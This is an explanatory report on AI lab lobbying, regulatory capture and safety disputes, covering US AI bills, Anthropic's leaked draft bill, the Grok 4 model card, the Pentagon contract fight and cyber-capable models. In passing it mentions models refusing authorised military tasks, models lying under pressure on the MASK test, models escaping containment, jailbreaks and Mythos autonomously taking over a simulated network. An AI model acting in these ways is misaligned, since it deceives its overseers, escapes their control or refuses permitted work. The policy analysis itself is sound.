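If the big labs want strict rules, they should support the strictest bills, oppose exemptions for small companies and spend money to elect candidates who promise more regulation. The table sets out their positions on four American bills. SB 1047, the most demanding of the three state bills, required audits and the ability to shut down models that had cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would do this nationally and add outside auditors. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

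| Bill | Support | Opposition, or attempts to change it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Elon Musk, head of xAI; Anthropic thought, after amendments, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but did not formally endorse it | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm | The governor vetoed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic | Technology trade groups; OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Law |
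| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI, when the governor signed an amended version | Andreessen's firm; earlier, an Anthropic co-founder criticised the bill's breadth | Law |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress, 2026 | Nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted, which did not include the trade group CCIA | Anthropic circulated a draft of its own, with weaker enforcement | Trahan is rewriting it |

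OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. If they had wanted strict rules to hold back competitors, they should have supported it, because they could have afforded the audits far more easily than a new company. Musk, the main exception, supported the bill, but he had warned about AI for years before he owned an AI lab.

Anthropic's record fits the charge better, but not very well. It never fully endorsed SB 1047, and the laws it did endorse were mild. In 2025, its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the RAISE Act's fines might threaten smaller companies, which does not fit well with wanting to drive those companies out. The bill's sponsor replied that the bill did not apply to them. Amodei now lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass, without mentioning Clark's criticism.

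Most of the political money has also gone against strict rules. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, opposes candidates who want tough state laws. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and then took back $25 million, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, which calls it "anti-regulation money". Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. A company would do this whether it sincerely wanted regulation or was seeking regulatory capture, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from the donation.

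The most plausible capture theory about Anthropic concerns its large competitors more than startups. A lab might ask the law to require what it already does, so that it pays nothing extra while those competitors have to catch up. A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described this tactic. It would explain why Anthropic supports transparency laws that match its own practices. It fits Amodei's newest proposals less well. He wants the law to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to help build its successors. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, so it would also have to change its practice if Congress agreed.

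### What people who study AI policy worry about

Wei and colleagues wanted to know what capture of AI policy would look like and how companies might achieve it. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, with current or former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation. Most interviewees were in the United States, with a few in Europe. The researchers contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed people a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

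Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. It means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, for example by publishing a voluntary safety policy that becomes the template for a law. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews, and academic capture, where company money shapes what universities study, came up in 10. Information management, which includes withholding facts about a model, came up in nine. Technology executives' status with politicians and influence through the media each came up in seven.

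Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak regulation, or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it applied. One said that AI developers had no business to protect yet, because they had not successfully commercialised their products. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic is now a listed company. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This still seems right for frontier labs, since a company that can raise several billion dollars to train a model can also pay $2 million for an auditor.

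Seventeen interviews can't show how common capture is, and showing the interviewees a table of mechanisms probably influenced which ones they mentioned. The interviews also took place before any of the four bills became law. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured by then, and Wei and colleagues warn against calling it captured while the debate continues.

They also question the sincerity of some accusers. Companies and executives, they write, sometimes make accusations of capture "that seem to serve their own interests", and their examples include Andreessen, his firm and LeCun. Andreessen's startups and Meta's open models both stood to gain from fewer rules. A later episode in Utah raises a similar doubt about opponents in government. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI bill that put its heaviest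 duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Concern for startups can't easily explain opposition to those duties, though the White House also wanted to avoid different rules in every state.

### The bill Anthropic wrote

In June 2026 Anthropic published a proposal for federal AI law called the Advanced AI Framework. It would cover only developers of very large models, and only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The company argued that transparency was no longer enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that Congress should not preempt (override) state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework.

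Preemption was already the most contentious part of the debate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft that Obernolte and Trahan developed into the FRONTIER Act. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze on state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains.

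Anthropic then turned its framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. The bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would register with the department, inspect the labs regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. A lab could pay its own evaluator if the payment did not depend on the result.

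The government's power to stop a model was much narrower. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and it had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. It also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or severe injury for more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could have suspended a model at all. The draft would also have overridden state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

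Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act and finds it weaker in several ways. Evaluators could certify themselves without a licence or any standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Because the draft overrode state laws and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules.

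Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought Anthropic's leaked draft bill would leave the public less protected than it is now. The draft told courts to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but did not mention the harm that leaving it running might do. It also appeared to stop states and their courts from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, wrote that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework, so by the company's own standard it should not have overridden any state law. Mowshowitz reproduces his comparison in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

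Bullock also partly defended the draft, calling it "pretty reasonable", and thought Anthropic deserved some credit for writing a safety bill when other labs had not. He noted that it required evaluators to work with labs continuously and gave them better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did. It was weakest on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. But he suggested that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit those powers if they didn't trust the president, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse them. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. Mowshowitz notes that the government had already blocked its Fable 5 model in what he calls a "terrible ad hoc fashion".

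Bullock's argument supports some parts of the bill better than others. Fear of a hostile president is a reason to make the Commerce Department go to court, but it doesn't justify stopping a state court from suspending a dangerous model, letting labs choose unlicensed evaluators, or having a judge weigh the harm on only one side. Those clauses would make sense for a company that wanted to keep as much control as possible over its own products. Bullock himself thought it "kind of wild" that the draft had no licensing.

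Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. He said the draft translated the framework into legislative language for discussion and did not include everything the company wanted. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough", and Anthropic would rewrite it to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. Cimino wanted courts to guard against abuse of the blocking power, but agreed that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. He said the damage threshold came from Californian law and that it was probably time to reconsider it.

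Cimino also pointed to places where the draft went further than earlier proposals. A court could halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model, and labs would have to report any model that escaped containment and gained access to outside systems. Mowshowitz, one of the draft's harshest critics, called the court power a big improvement, but he was not persuaded by the explanation that this was only a discussion draft. An organisation that expects to compromise normally starts by asking for more than it will accept, so a weak first draft suggests that Anthropic would have been content with a weak law.

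### What has happened since the leak

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trahan then began to rewrite the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November she published an outline in which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

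On 30 November Amodei published five principles for federal legislation. He asked for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing with power to block unsafe models, evaluators with the same access as employees, the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and safety thresholds that labs must meet before they develop more capable models. He now wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused even if they followed the rules, InfoCom reports.

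This is far stronger than the draft that leaked six weeks earlier, and much closer to what Bores and Calvin had asked for. It's hard to know how much of the change came from conviction. Anthropic had promised a revision before the election, and Cimino had said in October that newer ideas about pacing were not yet ready to put into a bill. But by the time Amodei accepted a federal floor, the Democrats had won and Trahan had already proposed one, so he was giving up something he probably could no longer get.

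Amodei's proposals have satisfied neither side. *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), published by the conservative site The Patriot Post, asks who would benefit most from the rules he wants. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), thinks slowing down isn't enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

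### Strict rules, weak rules and what each is worth

The leak is hard to reconcile with the theory Sacks has promoted. A company that wanted to burden its competitors with regulation would have asked for expensive audits, government licences and a regulator with broad powers. Anthropic privately asked for evaluators that labs could choose and pay themselves, and for a Commerce Department with no power to write new standards. These terms would have been cheap for its competitors too.

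They fit a different kind of capture, in which companies seek a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws. Capture through strict rules hurts competitors, as well as customers, who face higher prices and less choice. Weak rules benefit all the large labs together, and the losers can include anyone an unsafe model harms. They also let a lab truthfully advertise that it supports federal AI regulation.

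Weak rules may also be worth far more to a very large lab. Suppose the imaginary company with $50 billion in revenue earns half of it from one model. If a court suspended that model for three months, the company would lose $6.25 billion, more than 3,000 times its yearly compliance cost of $2 million. A lab in that position should care much more about who can stop its models than about whether a startup can afford an auditor.

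Other companies have sought something similar. OpenAI published its own proposal for federal law in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal specifies preemption far more fully than the safety thresholds, measurements and assessors that the rest of the plan depends on. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, argues for a single national standard partly because different state rules cost small businesses most. This is the same fixed-cost argument as before, but here it supports removing state rules. It's a fair point about laws that bind small businesses, such as the age-verification rules that CCIA's president mentioned, but it has little bearing on laws that apply only above $500 million in revenue.

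None of this proves that Anthropic attempted capture. The draft would have given labs duties that no federal law now imposes, and the company may have thought it the strongest bill that a Republican Congress would pass. Cimino said that some members of Congress had serious doubts about passing any AI law that did not limit state or federal regulation. But the leak does show that Anthropic was asking for less in private than it had called for in public. It is the best evidence so far that the company's policy work has fallen short of its reputation, and it runs counter to the accusation that Sacks, Vance and Andreessen have made.

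### Why a rule can profit its backers and still be good

In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in support of international limits on them. It was developing substitutes and stood to profit from selling them. Governments agreed on the limits the following year, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Rejecting the limits because DuPont would profit would have been a serious mistake.

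Wei and colleagues build this point into their definition of capture, which covers a policy only if industry influence produced it and it goes against the public interest. A good rule is not capture, even if a company lobbied for it for purely selfish reasons, so judging whether a rule is capture requires looking at what it would do.

Yandle's scrubbers suggest a practical test, which is whether a rule contains clauses that help its backer but that its stated purpose doesn't require. A duty to report when a model escapes containment passes easily, because it benefits everyone who might be harmed and burdens the lab that reports. The clause in the leaked draft that required judges to weigh the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of allowing it, fails because it protects developers and no safety purpose explains the omission.

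In his November proposals Amodei also asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and act against distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. These measures would slow foreign competitors that sell similar models for less, so Anthropic would gain from them directly, and far more than from any rule that exempts startups. But Amodei argues that a larger lead over China would give American labs time to be careful, and he could be right. That depends on whether the controls would slow Chinese labs, and on whether American labs would use the extra time for safety or to build the next model sooner.

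## What do AI labs accuse one another of?

When Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare a senator, he worked for Meta, a competitor. People at AI labs know better than almost anyone what careful testing involves, but they also gain when customers, recruits and governments think less of a competitor. Three disputes between July 2025 and September 2026 differ a great deal in what the critics alleged, whether an outsider could check it, what the critics stood to gain and what came of it.

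### xAI's missing model card

On 9 July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4, a new version of its chatbot. Musk claimed that it was smarter than almost all graduate students in every discipline at once. Grok had made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" a day earlier, but nobody mentioned this during the hour-long launch, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI also did not publish a model card (also called a system card), the report in which a lab describes how it tested a new model and what dangers it found.

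Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's launch of Grok "completely irresponsible". He complained that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that it was "unclear if any safety training was done". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs. He wrote that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but they at least did something to assess safety before release and documented what they found, whereas "xAI does not". Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible”* collects both men's posts.

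Anyone could confirm that Grok 4 had no model card and that xAI had promised something like one. Nolan (2025) points out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other labs committed to disclose what their models could do and how they assessed the risks. xAI did not answer her questions about whether a card existed.

Marks had less support for implying that xAI had done no testing. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said this was false and that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, so outsiders could not tell whether he or Marks was right, and Barak's word "unclear" was more accurate.

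Both critics worked for companies that sell competing chatbots. Barak wrote that he had hesitated to post for this reason, but that "it's not about competition". Readers couldn't verify that, but they didn't need to for the main complaint, because the card was missing regardless of why he mentioned it.

xAI published a card six weeks after the launch. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company named Grok 4's "expert-level biology capabilities" as the area of highest concern. On the text questions of a test about practical virology, where human experts score 22.1 per cent, the version on xAI's website scored 71 per cent. A high score doesn't prove that a model would help someone make a weapon, and xAI said it had added filters to block such help. But for six weeks the public had been using a model without knowing that its maker considered this its most worrying feature.

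The argument about whether Grok 4 was safe continued after the card came out. xAI reported that the model answered almost none of the harmful requests in its tests, even when testers tried jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, reports that about a week later Grok 4 still answered a plain request for instructions for making sarin, a nerve gas, though it soon stopped. The blogger guesses that xAI had tested the model mostly on requests that stated an intent to do harm.

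The same post criticises xAI's standard for the risk of losing control of a model. xAI would release a model if it lied on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 lied on 43 per cent, so it passed. A typical question instructs the model to promote a zoo and then asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Such questions test whether a model will lie to please whoever instructs it, which has little to do with whether it has dangerous aims of its own.

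xAI also removed every mention of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, a day or two after the card's first version appeared. It did not explain or announce the change, or update the date on the card. The first version had credited the institute with additional tests. The institute found that Grok 4 without safeguards could plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much as other leading models could. xAI kept the claim that "third-party testing" had found Grok 4 worse at hacking than a human professional.

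The criticism may have led xAI to publish the card, but xAI was also under pressure from the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, which took effect on 2 August. xAI mentions its European customers in the card. The card doesn't date the tests, so readers can't tell from it how many xAI had run before the launch.

xAI has since made a habit of publishing. Cards followed for Grok 4 Fast in September 2025, Grok 4.1 that November and Grok 4.20 in April 2026. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company specifies that it ran safety evaluations before release, which is the assurance Marks had found missing. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) even has a changelog that lists corrected results, including for MASK, so a reader can now see when xAI revises its figures.

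However, publishing more documentation did not improve xAI's reputation for safety. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, it fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, Axios reports. Outsiders can use a model card to judge a lab's precautions, and they may well find those precautions inadequate.

### The Pentagon contracts and "safety theater"

The American military was already using Anthropic's Claude widely, for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, when the two sides began to dispute the terms. The Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wanted to be allowed "any lawful use" of Claude, and argued that a private supplier should not dictate how the military uses technology it has bought. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February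 to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

He argued that the law permits too much surveillance. The American government can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. A few such records reveal little, but AI can assemble millions of them into a picture of anyone's life, so a contract that allows every lawful use allows this too. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He thought they might one day prove critical for defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough to run them.

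On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had until then reserved for foreign adversaries. The same day Sam Altman announced OpenAI had signed its own contract, which he said respected the same two limits.

Within hours Amodei sent his staff a 1,600-word memo, which the news site The Information published on 4 March. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes much of it. Amodei estimated that safeguards of the kind OpenAI was relying on were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. In the quoted passage he was discussing technical safeguards, such as filters and a model's trained refusals, though The Decoder applies his figures to the whole contract.

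His reasons were that a model asked to analyse location records can't determine whether they belong to Americans or foreigners, whether anybody consented to their collection, or whether a human will review its answer before someone fires a weapon. He also said that a user can often get around its refusals by lying about the data.

Amodei wrote that OpenAI had accepted the military deal mainly because "they cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses", according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot reproduced in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal*. He also called OpenAI's public statements "straight up lies".

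OpenAI claimed in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. It published several clauses, then added more on 2 March after criticism from the public and its own employees.

| Subject | What Anthropic wanted | OpenAI's clauses, 28 February | Added on 2 March | What critics still objected to |
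|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | A ban on mass surveillance, with a line on analysing data acquired in bulk | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with" existing law | No intentional surveillance, including with data bought from companies | The government often describes its collection of Americans' data as incidental |
| Autonomous weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires a human | Nothing | Hegseth can change department policy |
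| Spy agencies such as the NSA | No objection to lawful foreign intelligence | Handling of private information must follow existing law | OpenAI reported an assurance that they would not use its services without a new agreement | The assurance does not appear in the clauses OpenAI published |

OpenAI responded to the objection about Hegseth by saying that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes could not loosen it. The clauses OpenAI published only partly support this. They cite the weapons directive by date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", without a date.

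OpenAI also ran its models only in the cloud and argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The cloud restriction makes some weapons impractical, though a model in a data centre could presumably still choose targets for a drone with a good connection. Security-cleared OpenAI staff would also monitor the work. People who understand the context are a better answer to Amodei's technical argument than any filter, provided they can see what the military is doing and have the power to stop it.

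Outsiders could check very little of this, because OpenAI would not release the full contract. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security, promised a fuller explanation, then told someone online that she was not "obligated to share contract language with you". She also claimed that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercial data on Americans at scale, but The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) shows that the Pentagon had analysed such data for years.

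Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that only the contract could clear the matter up. If the protections were weak, he thought, OpenAI might know that its red lines were fake and want the publicity, or it might honestly understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. The full text would show how strong the protections were, but probably not which explanation was right. Amodei was sure it was the first, although he had seen no more of OpenAI's internal discussions than Rozenshtein had.

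Some of the critics also had interests of their own. Brad Carson, a former Army official who told The Intercept that he suspected "outright deception", co-founded a campaign group that Anthropic partly funds. Amodei had just lost a large customer to OpenAI. In a memo, he wrote that he especially wanted to keep Altman's account from persuading OpenAI's employees, whom every lab would like to hire. Because the memo was private, it is good evidence that Amodei believed what he wrote, but it doesn't show whether Altman was sincere.

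In his leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's staff "gullible" and its supporters "Twitter morons", although many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's two limits and Altman had publicly opposed the supply chain designation. Several people who had broadly sided with Amodei against the Pentagon objected, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. The leak was also badly timed, because the White House had been working on a way to calm the dispute, according to Semafor.

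The next day, Amodei apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was out of date. The second point was fair, because he had written the memo three days before OpenAI added its clause on bought data. He didn't say which of the memo's claims he still believed. Altman had admitted that OpenAI's hurried deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

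### What the later contracts and rulings added

On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements for classified work with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceX and the startup Reflection. DW reports that the agreements covered "lawful operational use" and left out Anthropic. Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies* carries a report that Google's terms allowed "any lawful government purpose".

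These deals support Amodei's account that the Pentagon wanted a supplier that would accept any use the law allowed. They also weaken his claim that OpenAI accepted to placate its employees, because if seven companies accepted similar wording, OpenAI's acceptance hardly needs a special explanation. The deals don't show whether OpenAI's safeguards have stopped the military from doing anything, which one would need to know to judge the "20% real" figure.

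Two courts have since ruled on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the supply chain designation was "illegal and baseless" and retaliation for the company's public criticism, as reported in Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised.

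The appeals judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with noble intentions, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Amodei could have judged OpenAI's contract the same way, because his argument that a model lacks information about where its data comes from would be just as strong if Altman had signed with the best intentions.

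### Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security holes in software that releasing it to everyone would be dangerous. Instead it gave access to a few dozen companies and other organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

Later that month Altman said on a podcast that Anthropic was using "fear-based marketing". He compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then offering to sell people a shelter. He also suggested that fear was a good way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few people who consider themselves trustworthy, but he acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were real.

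That concession makes the charge hard to test. If Altman had said that Mythos was no better at hacking than other models, an evaluator could have proved him wrong. But he accused Anthropic of exploiting a danger that was partly real, and he didn't say how much of it he thought was real. OpenAI also had an interest in the matter, because it sells a competing model and doesn't want customers to think Anthropic's is far better.

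The AI Security Institute had independently tested Mythos in two ways. One was capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos solved 73 per cent of those at expert level, which no model could do about a year earlier.

Single exercises don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so the institute also gave it a simulated company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, from exploring the network to gaining full control of it. The institute estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

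Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a model that finishes three of them runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's, because no security staff were trying to stop the intruder and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. So the tests support the claim that Mythos could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself, but they don't show that it could break into a bank.

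The results rule out simple criti-hype, in which Anthropic would have advertised a capability that Mythos didn't have. But an honest company and a cynical one would both publicise a real capability, so the results can't show which kind Anthropic is.

The tests also don't show that restricting Mythos was right. That depends on how many security holes the chosen organisations repaired during their head start, how soon attackers could get a similar model elsewhere, and what everyone else lost. A small hospital that wasn't on Anthropic's list had the same kind of holes in its software but no access to the tool that could find them. Altman's complaint about a trusted few therefore has some merit, even if he was wrong about the marketing.

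### OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety policy. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The version it began to release two days later refuses advanced hacking requests.

OpenAI had now announced that its own product was dangerous and that only selected people could use the dangerous part. This could look like hypocrisy. If Anthropic was engaging in fear-based marketing when it did this, there would need to be a reason to call it something else when OpenAI did.

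OpenAI could defend its restrictions on several grounds. Altman had already accepted that some of the concern was real, and a more capable model may need stricter limits than he thought necessary in April. OpenAI also restricted only certain features of Astra, whereas Anthropic had withheld all of Mythos from the public. A teacher or an accountant could use Astra for ordinary work, which weakens any suspicion that OpenAI wanted to keep the model for a few insiders.

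Still, Altman's inference looks poor after Astra. He had treated a lab's decision to warn about a model and restrict it as a sign that the lab was selling fear. OpenAI then made a broadly similar decision, presumably for reasons he thinks are good. Either restricting access is weak evidence of motive, or OpenAI is open to the same suspicion. But OpenAI's decision in September can't prove that Anthropic was sincere in April, because two companies can make the same choice for different reasons.

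### Missing documents and rivals' motives

xAI could have ended the main complaint against it on any day that summer by publishing a model card, and eventually it did. Altman had no comparable way to answer Amodei. He could have released the full contract, which would have helped the public a great deal, but a contract with excellent protections might still be the work of someone who only wanted to keep his staff happy. Anthropic could not disprove the marketing charge either. The better Mythos did in independent tests, the better the publicity.

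An accuser's interests also matter less when the complaint is about a document. Even if Barak had cared only about OpenAI's market share, xAI's card would still have been missing. But when Amodei said that OpenAI's leaders only wanted to placate their employees, his listeners had to rely on his judgement of competitors he was plainly angry with.

Both chief executives mixed claims about motive with claims that someone could test. Critics of a military customer can use Amodei's point about what a model can't know to ask who checks where the data came from. Altman's remark raised the question of who gets access to a powerful security tool and who decides. Both men could have raised these useful questions without guessing at each other's character.

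Three cases are too few to show that accusations about documents generally work better. These well-known disputes may differ from the many that never reached the press, and xAI was easy to criticise because it had made a written promise. The accusers also differed. Two researchers criticised xAI, while the other accusations came from chief executives, whose insults are more newsworthy. Testing the pattern would require collecting several years of accusations between labs, sorting them by what they alleged before looking at the results, and seeing which ones led a company to publish or change something.

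Asking for the document isn't always enough. Much of what OpenAI's models do for the Pentagon is classified, so the public would not see it even if OpenAI published the whole contract. Whether the safeguards work then depends partly on whether OpenAI's staff would object to misuse that nobody else could see, and whether their managers would support them. It is reasonable to ask about Altman's honesty in that case, but someone who competes with him for staff and customers is poorly placed to judge it.

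## How often have AI labs kept their safety promises?

xAI had promised in Seoul to disclose how it assessed its models' risks, and then released Grok 4 without any such disclosure. People who suspect safety-washing think this is typical of the industry. Their best evidence comes from audits, in which researchers take a list of written promises and check what each company did about them.

### Eight commitments to the White House

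In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what the models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They used only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

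OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30. Anthropic got 24 and Apple got four. The average across all 16 companies was 53 per cent, but the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another. With eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, it can't be more than 21, so the lower figure is the likelier one.)

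These scores don't measure the share of promises kept. A zero means the researchers found no published evidence, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Other scores are too generous. Companies that make no audio or images could get full marks for watermarking them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

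The easiest promises raised the average most. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. But only Google and the startup Inflection could show that they had "empowered" their trust and safety teams, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government.

### The promises in Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen companies made a more demanding promise to the British and South Korean governments. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to set out which risks the company considered intolerable. The company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below an intolerable level. Four more companies signed later.

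When the deadline came, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had not kept every part of the promise. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents on related subjects.

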